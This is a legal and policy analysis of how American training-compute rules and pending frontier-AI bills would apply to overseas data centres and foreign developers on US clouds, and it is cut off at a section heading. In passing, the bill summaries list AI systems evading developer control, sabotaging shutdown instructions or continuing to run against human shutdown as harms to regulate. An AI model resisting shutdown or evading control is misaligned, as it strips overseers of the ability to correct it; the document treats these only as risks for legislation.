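# How far an American training-compute rule would reach: US-owned data centres abroad and foreign developers on US cloud infrastructure

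## What a training-compute rule is, and what gives a state authority over a training run

A training-compute rule is a law that attaches a duty to training an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the computation involved passes a set amount. The duty may be to obtain a licence, file a report, undergo an audit or pause training. A training run is one sustained effort to improve a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.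 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

As of late 2026, no American federal law requires a licence for a training run. Any proposal for such a law has to define which runs count as American, because an American company can train a model in Malaysia and a French company can rent chips in Virginia over the internet.

### Counting the computation

The number of operations in a run is a different quantity from the speed of the chips, much as the distance a car has covered differs from how fast it goes, a comparison that Pistillo and colleagues draw. Some export controls limit speed, through a measure called aggregate total processing performance, and apply whether or not anyone trains a model on the chips. A training-compute rule looks at the distance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre,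 obtain it by multiplying four numbers:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models, and say that a leading training run usually lasts two to four months.

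Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. NVIDIA's datasheet puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but with a footnote: the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers equal to zero, and without it the speed is half as high. That leaves about 989 trillion, the figure that the European Commission (2025) uses in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. At 40% utilisation the sum is:

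10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

The number of chips the developer needs varies considerably with the assumptions. At 20% utilisation it needs about 65,000, and at 60% about 21,700. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that the AI company xAI reached at its Memphis site in July 2024, would finish the same run in about a month. An H100 works roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. A developer that switches to 8 bits can therefore reach the threshold with about half as many chips.

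A second way to count computation starts from the model. Training on each token, or piece of text, takes about two operations per active parameter on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Total computation is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

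The choice of method matters for jurisdiction because different companies hold the facts each method needs. A data-centre operator knows the number and type of chips and the hours of use, and cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and often treats these figures as trade secrets. A government with authority over the operator but not the developer can still make a rough hardware estimate, though it may have to guess at utilisation.

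Neither method determines what counts towards the total. The AI Act counts cumulative computation, including the main stage of training (pre-training), later adjustment on smaller datasets (fine-tuning) and the generation of artificial training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used for all 100, unless the data are public. It need not count failed experiments, safety testing, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one (distillation). The guidelines also allow an error of 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually used slightly more than 10^25.

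If compute is counted cumulatively, an American rule confined to American soil would need a provision on whether compute used abroad counts toward the threshold. For example, a developer might do 70% of the training in Texas and 30% in Norway, and pass the threshold only when the two are added together. The problem does not arise in the same form under the European guidelines, because the AI Act attaches its duties to models placed on the European market.

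### Why lawmakers use the count, and what it misses

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computation with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Computation needs hardware, and large clusters draw enough power to be noticeable. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, an operator can cut off a user, and only a few companies can design and make the most advanced chips. The physical side matters most for jurisdiction because a chip is always located in some country.

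A regulator also needs a signal early enough to act on. Developers plan large runs in detail because the runs are expensive, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would know one to three weeks before final pre-training starts that the model will pass the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Because large runs are expensive, lawmakers can also use a high threshold to avoid regulating universities and small firms.

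The compute threshold is a policy choice, and proposals differ on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. Those four would ban training outright at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, at 10^22 FLOP in one and 10^25 in the other two.

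The main weakness of all such thresholds is that computation predicts capability only loosely, and more loosely than it once did. Pre-training used to account for most of the gains. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the computing budget for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning, a shift they would not have expected a year earlier. Developers also get better answers by using more computation at inference, when a finished model responds to requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a small model can inherit much of a large one's performance through distillation, but under the European guidelines the large model's training does not count towards the small model's total.

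Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training computation for leading systems at about six months, so a threshold that covers only a handful of models in one year covers many more a few years later. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 for this reason. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds, because a model below the threshold today can match one that was above it some years ago. Developers also report their own compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of checking them.

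Most of these faults would affect an American rule whatever its boundary, so they give little help in choosing between versions. Relocation is the exception, because its seriousness depends almost entirely on which training runs the rule covers. Developers can use chips remotely from anywhere with a network connection, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that data centres and cloud companies could move to countries with lighter rules.

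### The parties to one run

A training run can involve at least six parties, which may have different nationalities. In a hypothetical case, a French company trains a model in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, using the 32,500 H100s from the example above.

| Party | Part in the run | Country in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs the model and orders the run | France |
| Parent | Owns the developer and finances it | Canada |
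| Data-centre owner | Owns the land and the building | Singapore |
| Operator | Owns the servers and keeps them running | Japan |
| Cloud reseller | Buys capacity from the operator and rents it to the developer | Netherlands |
| Chip supplier | Designed and sold the H100s | United States |

The case involves seven countries, including Malaysia as the host state. The chip is the only American link. If the parent company were American instead of Canadian, the case would resemble Google DeepMind, Google's British AI subsidiary, training a model abroad. It would become the case of a foreign developer on an American cloud if the operator were American instead of Japanese.

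These parties also differ in what they know about the run and whether they can stop it. The French developer knows the most about the model. The operator can see thousands of chips running at full load for three months and can switch them off, but its contract may name only the Dutch reseller as customer. The Singaporean owner may know little beyond the terms of the lease and how much electricity the site uses. Nvidia may know nothing about the run once it has sold the chips.

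Public data do not always separate these roles. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and counts a company as an operator if it either runs the site or sells cloud services from it. That is reasonable for a first estimate of who could influence a facility. A statute would need to be more exact, because a duty to keep records of chip use and a duty to identify the final customer may fall on different firms.

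### The bases of jurisdiction

In international law, a basis of jurisdiction is a fact that entitles a state to regulate something. The standard American reference is the American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law whose fourth edition on foreign relations dates from 2018. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that, under the fourth edition, every basis requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists five recognised bases. Two have little to do with training runs: passive personality, which covers conduct whose victims are the state's nationals, and universality, which covers conduct that the whole community of nations condemns.

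Territory is the least controversial basis for a state's authority. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders, so Malaysia can plainly regulate the run in Johor. France may also have authority if the engineers who launch and steer the run are in Paris. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) includes conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within a state's territory. By the same reasoning, the United States could arguably treat a run on chips in Malaysia as partly American conduct if a team in California directed it.

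The effects principle extends a state's territorial authority to conduct abroad. The fourth edition's wording, reproduced on H2O's online casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, covers conduct that has a substantial effect within the state's territory. American courts have used this basis most in competition law. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court applied the American antitrust statute to reinsurers based in Britain, although Britain already regulated them, because their alleged conspiracy harmed insurers in the United States. A licensing rule for training fits this pattern less well, because training by itself harms nobody in the United States. Any harm would come from a later release, theft or misuse of the model, and a licence has to come before any of that. The 1987 edition also covered conduct intended to have a substantial effect, but a developer seldom intends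 the harm that a safety rule is meant to prevent.

Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. It is the natural basis for a rule about American firms abroad, and Richardson and colleagues suggest that it could turn American data-centre operators into a "hook" for American authority in other countries. Such a rule would easily cover a company's foreign branch. A foreign subsidiary is harder to cover, because a company incorporated in another country ordinarily has that country's nationality, even if an American parent owns every share.

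The remaining basis is protection of the state, which allows a government to act against certain conduct by foreigners abroad. The Restatement's text, which appears in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, covers only conduct directed against the state's security or a limited class of similar interests, such as espionage, counterfeiting the currency and lying to consular officials. A foreign laboratory training a commercial model is not obviously doing any of this. The argument for US authority would be stronger if the laboratory were training a model for a military programme aimed at the United States.

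The hard cases are those with a real but weak connection to the state making the rule. Ryngaert asks whether a payment between two foreigners has a genuine territorial link to the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank, and in other work he has argued that it does not. The same question arises over whether an American-designed chip creates such a link for the run in Johor. Writing about lawsuits over abuses abroad, Ramsey (2009) raises the general concern in *International Law Limits on Investor Liability in Human Rights Litigation* that an American rule on what non-American entities do outside the United States may conflict with international law's limits on rule-making.

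### Making a rule and enforcing it

A valid basis gives a state jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the power to make a rule. The Restatement separates this from jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power to apply the law through courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel compliance. A state can make rules that reach far beyond its borders, but its power to enforce them mostly ends at the border. Without the host state's consent, it may not send inspectors into a foreign building, or seize servers or arrest anyone abroad.

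Suppose Congress required a licence for every large run on American-designed chips, anywhere in the world. Federal courts normally presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. They also try to read statutes in a way that avoids conflict with international law. If they cannot, Ryngaert notes, the statute prevails in American courts even if the United States breaches its obligations to other states as a result. So the French company could be violating a valid American law, but an American official would still need Malaysia's permission to enter the data centre in Johor.

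Washington can act on people and property within its reach. It can fine companies that have assets in the United States, order Nvidia to stop shipping chips or providing support, and keep the finished model from American customers. If an American company operated the site, the government could order its head office to cut off the customer, which would stop the training run without any US official going abroad. Malaysia might then forbid the local staff to obey. Richardson and colleagues also distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control, and write that whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements.

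### Where an American rule could draw its boundary

American lawmakers have four main ways to define which training runs a rule covers. A territorial rule covers runs on chips inside the United States, whoever conducts them. An ownership rule covers runs by American companies and the companies they control, wherever the chips are. A cloud-provider rule places duties on American firms that rent out computing capacity, and so indirectly reaches their foreign customers. A chip rule applies to American-designed hardware in foreign data centres, mainly through export controls.

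The United States could instead set conditions for models offered on the American market and agree with other governments on rules that each would apply to training runs within its jurisdiction. In the Johor case, only the chip rule would apply during training. A market condition would apply if the French company later offered the model to American customers, and an agreement would help if Malaysia or France had signed it.

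## Whom American laws and bills on frontier AI would cover

American measures on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly apply to companies based on how much computation they used and how much money they earn or spend. Few mention where training takes place. State laws require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add audits and emergency powers to halt a model. Proposals from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further by pausing development or requiring companies to get permission first.

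### Reporting duties in the 2023 order and the state laws

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that introduced the 10^26 threshold, required companies to tell the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model above it. They had to describe the training, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, had to report its existence and location. The order did not specify the nationality of the companies or where the training had to happen.

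In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a regulation that would have settled who had to report. It applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning an American citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. An American company training a model through a branch in Norway would have had to report, but its British subsidiary training in Britain probably would not, because the subsidiary would be organised under British law. BIS had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

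California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 and adds later fine-tuning to the total. It covers any person that has trained such a model or started to, even if neither the developer nor the training is in California. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not count as a small company.

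New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a geographic test. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A French developer that trained a frontier model in Malaysia and sold access to New Yorkers would meet that test. The 2025 version identified large developers by their training costs, but amendments in 2026 replaced this with a revenue test like California's.

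The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related state statutes on frontier safety. It names all three because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from enforcing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk.

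### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill does not define interstate or foreign commerce. Interstate commerce is trade between American states, and foreign commerce, in American constitutional law, is trade between the United States and other countries.

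The duties increase with the developer's size. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor each year and register. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must retain a federally licensed organisation to keep assessing its safety measures, but does not need a licence itself.

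Affiliates count towards the revenue and spending totals, but the bill's definition of an affiliate appears to be misdrafted. All three of its branches describe control through an intermediary, so the definition, read literally, covers a subsidiary held through a holding company but not one the parent owns directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and the Kill Switch Act's definition does not require an intermediary. It is also unclear how much of a foreign developer's spending would count, because the spending test includes only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A French company's payments to a Malaysian data centre might not qualify.

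Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it would create, no stated ground for rejecting a complete statement. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The statement must give the developer's principal place of business and each office it maintains in the United States, so a foreign company with an American office could easily complete it.

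A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a training run. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings.

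These orders have the widest reach of anything in the bill. They bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If a foreign developer ignored an order, Commerce could enforce it against an American parent and, arguably, an American cloud company that kept supplying the chips. The penalty could be up to $10 million for each day of violation, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. An order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would prevent a developer from evading it through distillation.

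### Shutdown powers in the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill's definition covers operators, although a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the duty as one on developers of the most powerful systems. To be covered, a company must run the system, or one that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. These conditions could cover a cloud company that hosts another firm's model, but could not cover a laboratory that trained a model and kept it for internal use.

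Under the other test, the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, valued at the prevailing US price of cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that price, and what the developer paid is irrelevant. A run on a company's own chips in Malaysia therefore has the same value as an identical run on rented chips in Virginia.

The number of operations that $100 million buys depends on the rental price. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the American price were $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would pay for 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. At $1, it would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26. Unlike a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the dollar threshold therefore allows more computing as rental prices fall.

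The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, the Secretary could order them to act. The listed measures apply to models already in operation, and none expressly provides for stopping a training run. The Act mentions foreign countries once, where it authorises investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". That would give American investigators authority under US law but no right to enter a foreign data centre. The clause also leaves open whether the Act covers foreign companies.

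Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The draft builds on a policy framework that the company published in June, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its annual revenue from AI exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A laboratory with no product to sell could qualify on spending alone, but it would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, which require both revenue and spending.

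According to Baker Botts, the draft would require safety tests, public reports and outside evaluation. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary broader power, allowing the Secretary to act without going to court first and to suspend development as well.

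### Proposals to pause development or require approval

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the broadest wording of these proposals, under which "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

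The ban depends on what a system can do, and accounts of the test vary. The sponsors' summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines them as systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Any version would be hard to apply to a training run in progress, because officials would have to predict the finished model's abilities, and they might well use a compute threshold to do so.

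On its face, "no person or entity" includes a French laboratory in Malaysia, but the penalties are better suited to American companies. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty". American authorities can dissolve an American corporation but not a French one. According to the summary, the United States would also commit to pursuing international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, which suggests that the sponsors did not expect the ban to reach foreign developers on its own.

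Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to licensing companies themselves. It is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release. The amount of computation would not affect who needs a charter.

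Jayapal says the rule would apply "if you want to be an AI company in this country". Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework neither defines an AI company nor explains how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. It could therefore require one charter for the whole Google group, a separate charter for Google DeepMind, or no charter for a subsidiary that operates in Britain. The framework would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Google owns both, so Congress would have to decide whether moving one into a subsidiary would comply.

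### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Who must comply | Affiliates | Link to a place | Strongest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Companies developing the model | Not specified | None for training | Reports |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Developer | Count towards revenue | None | Safety framework and incident reports |
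| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | 10^26; $500 million revenue | Developer | Count towards revenue | Developed, deployed or operating partly in New York (2025 text) | Safety framework and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Developer | Count towards size; emergency orders bind them | Interstate or foreign commerce | Audits, registration, emergency suspension |
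| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Operator that offers the system to others | Count towards revenue | None; allows investigations abroad | Shutdown capability and orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Capability | Any person or entity | Not in sponsors' summary | Not in sponsors' summary | Ban, pause, approval before deployment |
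| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Being an AI company; Congress decides from $1 billion in value | "AI company", undefined | Not specified | "In this country" | Charter, approval before release |
| Anthropic's draft (private) | Very large model, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Developer | Text not public | Text not public | Outside evaluation, court-ordered halt |

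### What the new Congress changes

None of the federal bills has become law as of early December 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, the House sent that bill to two committees the day it was introduced. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but each bill will get a new number and restart the committee process.

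The FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a different form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, so a stricter New York law could survive with its own geographic test. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes deals with training abroad.

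Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That leaves them four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes with everyone present, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported.

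The bills with Republican co-authors therefore have a better chance of passing for now. Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act and expect Lieu to press for the Kill Switch Act. Moran, his Republican partner on that bill, also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. Restrictions on chip exports could come sooner, because their supporters want to attach them to this year's defence bill.

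### What the bills leave for courts and agencies to decide

The Johor example shows how much the FRONTIER Act leaves open. If the French company already sells AI services to American customers, it is very probably operating in foreign commerce. The argument for that is much weaker if the company's only American connection is that the data-centre operator once bought chips from Nvidia.

It is also unclear whether the bill would apply before a model is finished. It covers models "made available or used" in commerce, and a half-trained model is neither on sale nor in ordinary use. A court might still apply the Act during training, because the definition of a developer includes one that has only started a training run, and because emergency orders can suspend development. Or it might hold that the Act applies only once the model reaches the American market, in which case the rule would affect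 a foreign developer much like a condition on selling in the United States.

The computation total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, with no exception for chips abroad, so a developer that split a run between Texas and Norway would have to add the two parts together. It is less clear which company in a corporate group is the developer. If Google's managers in California ordered a run that Google DeepMind's staff carried out in London, Google might have "initiated" the training and Google DeepMind might have "trained" the model. Both could then owe the same reports.

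The Commerce Department would have little power to settle these points by regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". It covers safety frameworks, assessors, reporting procedures and what counts as a substantial modification. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. None of these powers provides for a geographic boundary. Judges would have to draw one when a developer contested a fine or an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act sends disputes over emergency orders to the federal district court in Washington.

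The AI Kill Switch Act leaves more to the agency by instructing the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary could try to use that power to include or exclude foreign operators with American customers. A company might challenge that choice. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but Congress can still delegate the power to define a term. Under either bill, a court would start from the presumption that federal statutes do not apply abroad, and a general reference to foreign commerce may not be enough to overcome it.

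## The case for covering only training on American soil

The main argument for a territorial rule, which would cover only chips in the United States, is that the government could enforce it without another country's permission. Federal inspectors could enter a data centre in Virginia with a warrant, count the chips and read the usage logs. A federal judge could order the operator to stop a training run, and the power company could disconnect the site if the operator refused.

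Large runs are also hard to hide from a power company. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 32,500 chips in the earlier example could draw about 23 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. BIS guidance from May 2025 already advises exporters to look more closely at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A domestic regulator could find such sites in utilities' connection records.

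The rule would need no special clause to cover foreign developers who train in the United States. A French company renting chips in Virginia would have the same duties as an American one, though officials might still need the cloud provider's help to identify it. The rule would also cover a large share of the world's hardware from the start, since the United States has about 54% of global computing capacity, according to an estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite.

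A territorial rule also avoids disputes with host countries. If Washington licensed runs in Norway because an American company had ordered them, Norway could claim the same power over Norwegian companies' runs in Texas, and a joint project might need several licences with conflicting terms. Congress would get roughly the same rule if the law didn't mention geography, because American courts generally presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States.

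### The presumption against extraterritoriality

Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a way of reading statutes and does not limit Congress's power, so Congress can regulate training in Norway if it writes the law clearly enough.

The modern version of the doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In 2001 the bank wrote down the value of HomeSide, its Florida mortgage-servicing company, by $2.2 billion. Australians who had bought the bank's shares abroad sued in New York, alleging that HomeSide's executives had manipulated the models behind the valuation. The American securities-fraud provision had no wording about foreign share sales. For decades, lower courts had filled such gaps by asking what Congress would have wanted. The Court rejected that approach and held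 that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise.

The investors also argued that their case was domestic because the deception had taken place in Florida. The Court answered that few foreign cases lack any contact with the United States, so the contact must be the one that concerned Congress. In the securities statute, Congress was concerned with where people bought and sold shares, and these investors had done so abroad. According to a commentary on the case, *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd*, Congress soon changed part of the result by authorising the federal government and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not private investors, to sue over foreign transactions.

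In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*, the Supreme Court (2016) turned this reasoning into a test with two steps:

1. Has Congress given a clear, affirmative indication that the provision applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as Congress provided.
2. If not, what is the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and did the conduct relevant to that focus happen in the United States? If it did, the case is domestic even if other conduct happened abroad. If it did not, other American contacts make no difference.

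*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* shows how clear Congress has to be. The European Community accused RJR Nabisco, a tobacco company, of helping to launder drug money through cigarette purchases, and sued under RICO, the federal racketeering statute. RICO has no general clause on foreign conduct, but it builds on a list of other crimes, and the money-laundering statute on that list expressly covers acts by Americans outside the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court found this enough to extend RICO's criminal provisions abroad, but required victims who sue under RICO to show an injury inside the United States. Courts therefore examine a statute provision by provision. If Congress extended a licensing duty to foreign training runs but not the section on penalties, a company that breached the duty abroad might not be fined.

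A provision that covers only domestic acts can still have consequences abroad. In *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp* (2018), ION had shipped American-made components to companies abroad, which assembled them into an ocean-floor surveying system that competed with one WesternGeco had patented. The relevant patent provision prohibited supplying such components from the United States, so the conduct that mattered was domestic. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that WesternGeco could recover profits lost on foreign business, which a jury had put at $93.4 million.

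The Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American manufacturer of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks, mostly on products sold in Europe. The trademark statute defines commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, and the Court held that even this definition did not extend the statute abroad. The justices then split five to four over what makes a claim domestic. Four thought it enough that American customers were likely to be confused, but the majority required the infringing use of the trademark to take place in the United States.

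That disagreement matters for AI because the purpose of a training law is to prevent harm. Under the minority's approach, a law meant to protect Americans from dangerous models might cover a training run in Norway, since the harm could occur in the United States. Under the majority's approach, it would not cover that run unless some of the regulated conduct took place in the United States.

The majority was concerned about friction with other countries. The European Commission had told the justices that policing infringement in Germany would be an "unseemly" intrusion. The opinion also relied on treaties under which each country protects trademarks within its own borders. No comparable treaty divides up authority over AI training, so that argument is weaker here. The presumption still applies, because the Court said in *Morrison* that it does not depend on a conflict with foreign law.

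The second step is hard to predict. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* describes "focus" as a "rather mushy directive" and cites the law professor Lea Brilmayer's point that it leaves judges to decide which American contacts count. The Transnational Litigation Blog post, whose author filed a brief supporting the minority's position in *Abitron*, objects that requiring domestic conduct can exclude cases Congress wanted to cover. It also points out that the Court in *RJR Nabisco* wrote about conduct but looked only at where the injury occurred. A court could therefore have some discretion in how it reads a new AI statute.

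### What the presumption does to the current bills

The FRONTIER Act's references to "interstate or foreign commerce" would almost certainly not extend its duties to training abroad, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that such wording does not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The phrase "no person or entity" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same problem, unless the bill contains more specific wording. The *Abitron* majority repeated an earlier holding that general words such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption.

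The AI Kill Switch Act's clause on investigations abroad would probably extend only the power to investigate. In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court reasoned that one part of the securities statute would not have needed to mention foreign application expressly if the rest already applied abroad. A company could similarly argue that the Act's shutdown duties do not apply abroad, although the government could answer that those duties concern systems serving American users.

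Supporters of a territorial rule would therefore have little to remove from these bills, but they would still need to define what it means for training to happen in the United States.

### Where a remotely directed run takes place

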